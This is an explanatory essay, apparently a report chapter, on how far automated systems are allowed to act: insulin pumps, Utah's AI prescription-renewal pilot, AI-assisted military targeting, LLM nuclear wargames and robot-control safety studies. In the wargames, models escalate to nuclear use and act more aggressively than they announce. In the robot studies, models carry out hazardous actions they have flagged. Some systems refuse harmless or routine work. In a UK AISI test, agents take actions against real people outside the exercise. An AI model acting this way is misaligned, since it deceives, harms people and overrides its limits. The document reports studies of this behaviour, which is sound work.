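An automated insulin delivery system is allowed to do more than a sepsis alarm because it can act without a person's approval. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a controller adjusts an insulin pump. Too much insulin can cause a fatal drop in glucose, while too little for several hours can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

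Control-IQ, made by Tandem Diabetes Care, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. In its standard setting, it increases the background flow of insulin if predicted glucose is above 160 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), reduces the flow if it is below about 112, and stops the flow if it is below 70. If predicted glucose is above 180, it can also give a correction dose, but only 60% of the calculated amount, never more than 6 units, and at most once an hour. Users still have to enter their meals. If the pump receives no sensor readings for 20 minutes, it returns to the background rate programmed for that person.

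Tandem therefore limited both the size and the frequency of correction doses, whereas Boeing limited only the size of each MCAS activation. However, Tandem's 6-unit cap is loose. In someone whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL for each unit, a 6-unit dose would lower it by 300 mg/dL, easily enough to kill if the sensor had wrongly reported a high level. The glucose prediction limits doses more tightly, but it depends on the sensor.

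In the main trial, Brown and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 112 people with type 1 diabetes to Control-IQ and 56 to an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor. Over six months, the Control-IQ group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, a gain of more than two hours a day. The other group stayed at 59%. Nobody had a severe episode of low glucose, but one Control-IQ user developed ketoacidosis after the tubing that delivers insulin failed.

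Random assignment makes this much better evidence of benefit than a fleet record, but it is weaker evidence about rare harm. The Control-IQ group contributed only 56 patient-years, so even with no severe episodes, the true rate could be as high as one per 19 patient-years, by the same calculation as for clean miles.

Recalls show what the trial was too small to find, and several involved parts outside the dosing algorithm:

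- Medtronic recalled pumps in its MiniMed 600 series because a ring that holds the insulin cartridge could break, letting through too much insulin or too little. By early 2020 there were reports of 2,175 injuries and one death. A dose limit in software counts the insulin it has ordered, which may not be what a broken pump delivers.
- In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that kept crashing and restarting. This drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down, and users reported 224 injuries.
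- In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors gave falsely low readings. It had received reports of 736 serious events and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected. Most people use such sensors without an automated pump, so these figures are not a record of pump failures, but a pump that trusted a falsely low reading would withhold insulin.

So stopping is not automatically safe for an insulin pump, or for a taxi on a freeway. Control-IQ's return to a programmed rate is a reasonable compromise, but it works only when the controller detects that it has lost the sensor's signal. It does not protect against a wrong reading, which the controller cannot distinguish from a correct one.

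Strict conditions for leaving automatic mode can also make a system less safe, because people who are interrupted too often may switch that mode off. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2016, prompted users to do a finger-prick test after four hours at its maximum insulin rate or two and a half at its minimum. If the user didn't do the test, it switched to a cautious fixed rate and then to manual mode. In one clinic's study, about a third of users had given up the automatic mode within a year.

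### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah announced that Doctronic's software could renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title, is unusually detailed about what the software may do. The software may renew a patient's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more.

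A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their medicine. The software checks a national prescription database, then asks about symptoms, side effects, allergies and other drugs. It must refer the patient to a doctor if it finds conflicting information or a newer prescription with a different dose, or if the case is too complex for its guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a reporter tried to renew a drug, but the software refused and passed the request to a doctor.

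*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 permitted drugs. Most are routine, such as blood pressure tablets and antidepressants, but the list also includes the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban. Two other drugs on it are flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can cause dangerous ones in patients with heart damage, and ketorolac, a painkiller whose tablets nobody should take for more than five days because of the risk of bleeding. The list gives no doses or forms, so the ketorolac entry may refer to eye drops. A list of names is easy to enforce, but it doesn't show whether a drug is safe for the person requesting it.

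Human review is supposed to shrink in three phases. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, then every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone there, and then 5% to 10% of renewals a month. Accounts differ. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company samples only 10% of cases in the second phase. Axios, citing Politico, reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug.

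That difference matters because 250 patients is a small test. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at 95% confidence. Spread over 192 drugs, 250 patients is also little more than one per drug, so the test might not include anyone taking flecainide. Having 250 patients per class would at least test the riskier classes separately.

### The pilot's results and critics

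After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For 97% of them, either the first or a second doctor found renewal appropriate. Doctors thought the software was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew and referred to them.

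The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and automation bias may have made them more likely to agree with the software. Utah has since started an independent evaluation. The state's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that doctors agree with the software about as often as they agree with each other, which is the right comparison. The slides also report that one drug was removed from the permitted list and that the requirements on access to patients' records were improved.

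The agreement sets no numerical threshold for moving to the next phase. In a separate pilot, in which a company called Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement in the first phase and more than 99% in the second. Doctronic's 91% would miss both thresholds, although some of its disagreements were only requests for more information.

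In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. This is a fair defence of the first phase, but it isn't evidence that the third phase is safe. The state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctors were still authorising every prescription then, so, as with Tesla's supervised system, the record measures the software and the person together.

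Michelle Mello of Stanford criticizes the contract as unclear about Doctronic's accountability when an error injures a patient, according to TechTarget. The agreement preserves a patient's right to sue. But it also removes one reason for doctors to look closely at renewals, because the state promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the software, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient.

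In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes a one-year programme in which an AI examines people with mild to moderate acne and prescribes for them. Acne is a low-risk condition to start with, but diagnosing a patient is a different task from renewing a prescription a doctor chose, so the Doctronic results are little evidence of how well an AI can diagnose.

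### Intended use and planned updates

The FDA normally authorises what a medical device may be used for in the United States. A device's intended use is the general purpose its maker offers it for, and its indications for use specify the disease and the patients. IDx-DR, for example, examines photographs of the retina without a doctor reading them. In 2018 the FDA authorised it to detect diabetic eye disease that is more than mild, using one model of camera, in adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease. Abràmoff and colleagues had tested it on 900 such people in primary care clinics, where it detected 87% of cases and correctly cleared 91% of those without the disease. The FDA's limits match this evidence fairly closely, including the camera.

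Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that Doctronic's software also meets the FDA's definition of a device. Utah and the company reply that prescribing is part of medical practice, which states regulate. By July the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Bressman doubts that device rules suit a system that can do many clinical tasks, and would prefer something like a medical licence, with national standards and continued monitoring.

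Device rules do have the advantage of covering updates. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. But it can get specified changes approved in advance under a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. The plan describes each change, how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and its benefits and risks.

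Suppose the maker of a retina system wants to retrain it on more photographs. Its plan could let the company release the new version without asking the regulator again, provided that version still detects at least 85% of cases in a fixed set of images kept out of training. The company could not use the plan to begin diagnosing glaucoma, because the plan has to stay within the system's intended use. The test is the weak point, because underspecification could let a worse version pass.

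Utah's agreement is looser. It provides for regular updates, and its phases are based on the number of patients, not the software version. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors found it too cautious. That may well improve the system, but if the company tunes it after the first 250 patients, the reviews from that phase apply to a version no longer in use.

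Even a precise intended use mainly restricts the company that makes the device. American doctors may legally use an authorised device on patients outside its indications, and trials seldom cover those patients because researchers enrol the people for whom the maker wants approval. Some doctors gave Control-IQ to people with type 2 diabetes before the FDA extended its indications to adults with that disease in February 2025. A randomised trial of 319 adults, published the next month, found that automated insulin delivery improved average glucose more than usual treatment did. Before that trial, the evidence available to doctors was mostly small studies without a control group.

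## What is known from AI-assisted targeting in war

Outsiders can't check a targeting system in a war the way researchers check a sepsis model, by looking up which patients fell ill. The army holds the list of targets, the reasons for choosing them and often the only count of mistakes, so the public has to rely on UN investigators, journalists with anonymous sources, companies that sell drones, and officials defending their own decisions. These sources describe four cases in enough detail to compare: a Turkish drone in Libya, Israeli target lists in Gaza, self-guiding drones in Ukraine, and the American Maven system in the war on Iran.

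### Proposing a target and attacking it

A decision-support system, such as Israel's Lavender or the American Maven, analyses data and proposes targets. A person then decides whether to attack, usually with an ordinary bomb or missile. An autonomous weapon, such as the Harpy in its autonomous mode, attacks without a person making that decision. Formally, a decision-support system has a very small mandate, because it may only make suggestions.

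In practice, the size of the system's mandate depends on how thoroughly people review its targets. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a system proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers with an hour for each target and fresh satellite images might catch 80 of the errors. With 20 seconds and only the system's own summary, they might catch five, and the army would attack 95 wrong targets instead of 20. Experiments have tested how readily people accept such advice, but even a very sceptical reviewer can find only the errors that the check can reveal.

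A commander can reasonably approve a strike on a radar station in seconds if analysts have studied the site for years and looked at it again that morning. Asking what people checked, and when, is therefore more useful than asking how long the last person took to approve the strike.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo there, reported on fighting in 2020 between the government in Tripoli and forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that Haftar's retreating troops and convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones or by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. It added that the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. Many news outlets took this to be the first time a machine had hunted people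 on its own.

The panel's words don't establish that. They describe what the weapon was programmed to do, but don't identify any attack in which the software chose the target, or any person it killed. "Remotely engaged" could suggest that an operator was involved. The wreckage of a Kargu-2 can show that someone broke the embargo, but it looks much the same whether a person or the software picked the target. Settling the question would probably take the drone's logs or testimony from its crew.

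STM's chief executive later said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. The company had earlier advertised the Kargu's autonomous abilities, which it had a commercial reason to emphasise before the report and a reason to play down afterwards. A crew may have used an autonomous mode in Libya, but the public evidence for this is weak.

If a crew did, parts of the mandate were narrow. A Kargu-2 can fly for about half an hour, operates within several kilometres of its crew, and carries one small warhead. The target definition would have been the weak part. A radar gives off a distinctive signal, but a camera has much more trouble telling a retreating soldier from a civilian driver or a soldier trying to surrender.

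### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's army has used at least two systems to produce targets in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings, and Lavender helps identify people. The most detailed account of Lavender is an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

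According to these officers, Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The army chose a cutoff and treated everyone above it as a potential target, as many as 37,000 people early in the war. Staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. Commanders then broadly approved the use of its lists. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

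A check of that kind can remove a woman Lavender has listed by mistake, but it would miss a male teacher who has inherited a fighter's phone. If the 10% error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly, though nobody has published how many of them the army attacked. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could have approved all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

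The true error rate may have been higher. One source told Abraham that the training data applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely, including to civil defence workers. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified operatives. People also changed phones and homes as the war went on, so a check from the first weeks would have become a less and less reliable measure of the later lists' accuracy.

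The officers also said the army was prepared to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 in a strike on some senior commanders. Another program signalled when a listed man had gone home, and the army often bombed him there, using unguided bombs if he was junior.

The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. Analysts use Lavender in both accounts, but the accounts differ on whether the analysts' check was independent in practice. Outsiders could judge that only from records of how often analysts rejected a name and why.

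Other evidence supports parts of the officers' account. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. That fits the limits Abraham's sources described, but it does not confirm the 20-second reviews or the error rate. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said on the record that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel produced 100 in a day.

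Nearly every part of the mandate seems to have been broad. The target definition included junior members, the area included family homes, and the list had tens of thousands of names. People chose these limits, and a more accurate Lavender would not have changed them. If an officer may kill 15 civilians to kill one low-ranking militant, most of the dead can be civilians even when the software has identified the militant correctly.

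### Drones that finish the flight alone in Ukraine

Pilots steer most small attack drones in Ukraine by watching video from an onboard camera. This method often fails near the target, because jamming can cut the radio link, and a hill or a row of trees can block it as the drone descends. Developers on both sides have therefore added terminal guidance, which lets the drone fly the last stretch by itself.

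The pilot finds a target on the screen and locks onto it. Software then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it, even if the link drops. The pilot still chooses what to attack, so the software automates only the aiming. But it can make mistakes, such as switching from a camouflaged truck to a similar shape beside it, and once the link is gone, nobody can call off the attack.

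The most widely quoted hit rates come from Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. Bondar wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%, and that one or two drones could now do the job of eight or nine. The two claims are consistent, since at a 10–20% success rate a hit takes five to ten drones on average. But such figures come largely from soldiers and manufacturers, and no one has published a controlled trial. The units that receive the new drones may also have better pilots. An improvement is plausible because jamming brings down many manually flown drones, but its size is uncertain.

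Letting software find its own targets is a much bigger step. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone had already attacked without human oversight on a small scale. But in March 2026, Air Force Times quoted a Ukrainian developer named Matviyuk as saying that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets, because they are camouflaged. According to the article, the Ukrainian drone companies interviewed consider the risk of collateral damage too high. It is hard to know how much further front-line units had gone by late 2026, since both armies keep their methods secret and manufacturers like to describe their products as autonomous. There is better evidence that pilots usually choose the target and software increasingly handles the approach.

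Terminal guidance is the most limited of the four cases. A person picks the target, and the AI steers one warhead to it over a short flight. A drone travelling at 100 kilometres per hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, so little can change before it hits. Developers are trying to extend that distance. Over five kilometres, the same drone would fly on its own for three minutes, long enough for a bus to pull up beside the target.

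### A thousand targets in a day

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the American military, combines hundreds of intelligence sources, identifies targets and ranks them. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to officials, it also helped choose the weapons. In the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan writes that Anthropic's language model Claude provided an additional layer of reasoning within Maven.

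The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and more than 13,000 within 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that AI had reduced the time some processes took from hours or days to seconds. No one has published how long reviewers spent on each target. Reviews may have taken longer than seconds, because planners had been building target lists for Iran for years.

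Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), calls the time operators have to review intelligence "exceedingly small" and expects mistakes as a result. He also warns that a flaw in the software's design can have outsized effects because the software does so much of the work of combining intelligence. The danger of a shared fault applies here too, because this system supplies targets to the whole force.

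The one published measure of how well Maven recognises objects comes from Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, cited by Air Force Times. Maven was about 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The system has probably improved since. But the best-documented mistake of the war did not depend on recognising an object in an image.

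### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports 156 dead, 120 of them children. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157, and Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports at least 165. Investigators at Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and ProPublica notes that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

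The missiles seem to have gone where their users sent them. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that accurate guided weapons had hit the school, not weapons that had malfunctioned and strayed. The error was in the choice of target, and reporters have traced much of its history:

- The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces.
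- Between mid-2015 and early 2016 the site gained separate entrances, and a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).
- In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the note never reached those who needed it because the systems did not communicate with each other.
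- In the weeks before the war, planners reportedly added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets, which left much more to review, as Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relates from The Washington Post.
- Officers at Central Command then created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a preliminary finding that Futurism cites from The New York Times.

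People disagree about how much AI contributed to the Minab school strike in Iran. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) recounts that officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg the causes were outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), the investigators also blamed stale satellite imagery. Unnamed sources cited in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played, according to *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026).

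Semafor's sources could be right that people made the mistake, and the Pentagon's investigators could also be right that those people relied too heavily on AI. Software can process a wrong record as its makers intended, and a fast process can leave people too little time to question that record. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. But nobody outside the investigation can tell whether Maven put the school on the list, moved it up the list or only displayed it.

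The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike. A lack of early evidence does not seem to explain the delay, since an American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of a school had been hit, according to a reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Cooper told Congress in May only that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the attack and had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission had asked American officials for information but received no reply, so it too worked without the targeting records.

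Each missile at Minab had a precise aim point, so the mandate was very narrow in that respect, but the target's validity seems to have had no effective time limit. A base that was a lawful target in 2013 stayed in the database after part of it had become a school. An expiry date would guard against this kind of error. For example, a rule could bar strikes on any fixed site unless an analyst has examined an image of it from the past three months. This would work whether the mistake came from software or from a person, as long as the analyst looked at the image and not at the old label.

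Such a rule would take time to follow, but perhaps less than the pace of the war suggests. At an hour per site, 125 analysts could check 1,000 sites in one eight-hour day. Because buildings do not move and the attackers chose when to start the war, analysts could have done much of this work beforehand. Checking mobile missile launchers would be much harder, because they may leave before anyone finishes.

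### How the four mandates compare

| | Targets | Area and time | Number of strikes | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2 in Libya | Troops and convoys; any software criteria are unknown | Several kilometres, about half an hour | One per drone | Disputed |
| Lavender in Gaza | Suspected militants, including junior ones | All of Gaza, including homes, for months | Up to 37,000 people listed; number attacked unknown | Reportedly about 20 seconds; the army says analysts check independently |
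| Terminal guidance in Ukraine | One object chosen by the pilot | The last stretch of the flight, usually seconds | One per drone | The pilot chooses before the lock; often no recall afterwards |
| Maven in Iran | Sites in intelligence databases, some of them out of date | All of Iran, for weeks | More than 13,000 in 38 days | People approve; time per target unpublished |

The two systems that only give advice were associated with far more strikes than the two kinds of drone. Their suggestions could cover a whole territory for weeks, and neither had a known cap on the number of targets. A drone that chose its own target would carry only one small warhead, though it would worry many people more, with some reason, since nobody could correct it. A rule based only on who makes the final decision would class the Kargu-2 as the dangerous case and leave out the scale of the advisory systems.

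### Could AI targeting spare civilians?

Supporters of these systems point out that people make terrible targeting mistakes without AI. In August 2021, American analysts watched a car in Kabul for about eight hours and concluded that its driver was a terrorist. The resulting strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The long review did not help because the analysts interpreted everything they saw in light of their first assumption. A program could compare a target record with recent images, warn that a site has gained a playground, or detect a child walking into view, and fatigue would not affect it during a long shift.

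Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, has made the most careful version of this case. In a 2022 study for the research organisation CNA, Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski examined how civilians were harmed in past operations and identified points where AI could help, such as by detecting people a crew had missed. The study identifies an opportunity, but it does not show that armies use AI in these ways or that it works. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so do not get them. He thinks that AI can speed up the errors that come from unchallenged assumptions if it merely copies current practice.

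Central Command has moved in the direction Lewis recommends. After Minab, it tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This seems sensible, because a false warning takes some of an analyst's time, whereas a false target can kill a classroom of children. The checks would help less if they relied on the same outdated database as the targeting software.

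The other evidence for a benefit is weaker. Israeli officials have said that the Gospel allows precise strikes with little harm to civilians, but they have an interest in saying so. The Ukrainian hit rates imply that fewer drones go astray, which could protect people in a town. But those rates measure how often drones hit the chosen target, not whether the target was the right one.

Even if AI makes strikes more accurate, it could leave more civilians dead, because the total depends on the number of strikes as well as the error rate. Suppose an army without AI hits 100 targets a day, of which 2% are wrong. With AI it hits 1,000 a day, of which 0.5% are wrong. Each strike is a quarter as likely to be a mistake, but the number of wrong strikes rises from two a day to five. A faster campaign might offset this by ending sooner, though Iran is a discouraging example so far. By July, Cooper had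 reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, and in late November the fighting was still going on.

Researchers would need to compare similar operations with and without AI to find out whether it reduces harm, and no public dataset allows this. Gaza differs from earlier wars in its density and the intensity of the bombing, and the army loosened its limits on civilian deaths around the time it began to rely on Lavender. In 2025 the Pentagon had started to dismantle its programme for reducing civilian harm, which might have made a mistake like Minab more likely with or without Maven. Even the number of mistakes in Iran is disputed. The New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 health facilities, and Cooper denied that American munitions were involved in any of them except the Minab school, according to Airwars.

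Armies could produce some of the missing evidence. Central Command could run its new checks on the target list as it stood on 27 February and count how many schools, clinics and homes they flag. Analysts could then examine a random sample of the sites the checks passed to estimate how many errors remained.

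## How language models behave in simulated wars and real tasks

Outsiders can run a language model through an invented crisis repeatedly, which they can't do with a targeting decision from a real war. They can change one condition at a time, such as a deadline, to see whether the model's choices change. The weakness of these simulations is that nothing real is at stake. Tests in which models control robots come closer to real use. In July 2026, a model attacked a real software project during a test.

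### The first wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five language models, including GPT-4, by having them play the governments of eight invented countries in three situations: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers scored the actions by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

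All five models tended to escalate, even in the calm world, often by building up arms until someone used them. Sudden escalations were hard to predict. Nuclear attacks were rare, and the most extreme behaviour came from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm.

These models are now very old. The study matters mainly because later researchers built on its design or argued with it.

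### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The most detailed successor is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Seven scenarios varied the stakes, from the trust of allies to the survival of a regime.

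On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and then forecast its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of its intended action and a private action, and the two didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could respond to the other's move that turn. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, while Payne ranked them on a scale that ended at 1,000. Occasionally the program replaced a model's action with a more severe one to imitate an accident, and only that model was told.

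| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing badly.

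Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a simulated accident, but it had already chosen actions ranked at 725 and 950. Accidents of the same size would have done far less damage if it had stayed near the bottom of the scale. A limit on the size of actions therefore needs to leave room for error.

Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 more than the other models. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. These figures appear to represent one of six games and eight of eight, with the game against its own copy counted twice, once for each side. If deadlines made no difference and the games were independent, a split this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. But the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that their effect can't be fully separated from that of the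 rest of the scenario.

GPT-5.2 would have seemed cautious, perhaps too cautious, to anyone who had tested it only in open-ended crises. Its opponents also wrongly classed it as cautious. On the last turn of two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it.

Claude's actions matched its public signals 84% of the time when the stakes were low. But at higher levels of escalation, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced.

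### Are the models only playing?

One objection is that the models are playing a role. Their training text includes thrillers and books on nuclear strategy, so a model told to play a leader in a crisis may simply continue the story. Payne's design addresses this only in part. The numbers were hidden, so the models couldn't just climb a visible scale, and their written assessments often gave sensible reasons for a move. But a model can give sensible reasons while playing a role, and the models had little reason to surrender in a game with a winner.

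The results may also depend on the wording of the prompt. Payne's use of seven scenarios helps with this, though 21 games average only three per scenario. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) made two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier wargame and substantially reduced escalation. It concludes that calls to keep such models out of national security work are premature. The result is evidence that language models don't always escalate, but it is less reassuring about predictability. Nobody controls the wording in a real crisis, and if some small changes can reduce escalation, others may increase it.

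The third objection is that no one dies in a simulation. People may also be bolder in games than in office, and neither Rivera's team nor Payne compared the models with human players. Lamparth and colleagues did, in a 2024 study of a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, they found the models significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

Together, the wargames suggest that a model's behaviour in one setting can be a bad guide to its behaviour in another. They are poor evidence of how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. The objection about stakes assumes that a model would act differently if it knew the stakes were real, and researchers can test that assumption.

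### From chat to robot arms

General-purpose language models can now control robots by issuing commands to an arm based on camera images. Developers train and test these models for safety mostly in conversation, so using them to control a robot is a distribution shift.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a screwdriver into a toaster. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, and 18% to 25% of the time when they controlled a simulated two-armed robot, depending on the type of commands they issued. On a physical robot, six models that directed the position of the grippers refused in 18% of 612 trials, and three that set the angles of the joints refused in 41% of 252. GPT-5.6 Sol refused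 every request in text and none on the physical robot.

Some of these failures involved misidentified objects, as when two models described a baby doll as a bag. But giving the models a list of the objects on the table didn't raise the refusal rate. In other cases, a model recognised an object but did not predict what would happen to it. Models agreed to put the can on the burner in 174 physical trials, and their output never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models bring up those dangers in text.

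A model that agrees to a task may still fail at it, so a low refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of harm. Each task also had only one wording. *Inspect Robots* (2026) reports that, apart from one task, no model refused more than 5% of the time, but it used four of the same tasks and the same type of robot, so it adds little independent support.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested models on tasks closer to ordinary work. The instructions were harmless in themselves, but the scene contained a hazard. For example, someone asks the robot to move a knife off a chopping board, and the only free space is a child's toy box. Six models faced eleven such tasks in six settings, from a chat about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm. The model's input always included a clue to the hazard. Across all the models, the share of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator.

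| Test | What the researchers counted | In text or chat | Controlling a simulated robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, seven proprietary models | Dangerous requests not refused | 27% | 75–82% |
| Alt, three open-weight models | Dangerous actions carried out | about 19% | about 83% |
| Alt, three proprietary models | Dangerous actions carried out | about 9% | about 8% |

The whole increase in Alt's study came from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2% to 80%. The proprietary models showed no measurable increase, which seems to conflict with Sun's study, especially since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were tested in both. The two teams counted different things. Alt's models were also shown the clue and had a command for speaking to the operator, whereas Sun's often had to infer the danger from the object alone. These differences may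 explain the apparent conflict, but neither study tested this.

In 73% of Alt's unsafe episodes, the model flagged the hazard and then went ahead anyway. When a model declined, the simulated operator pushed back up to three times without adding any information about the danger, and models complied about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat. The safest models sometimes refused harmless tasks.

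### An attack outside the simulation

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do before their public release. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise in a simulated network 122 times in total, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in ten of those runs and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs.

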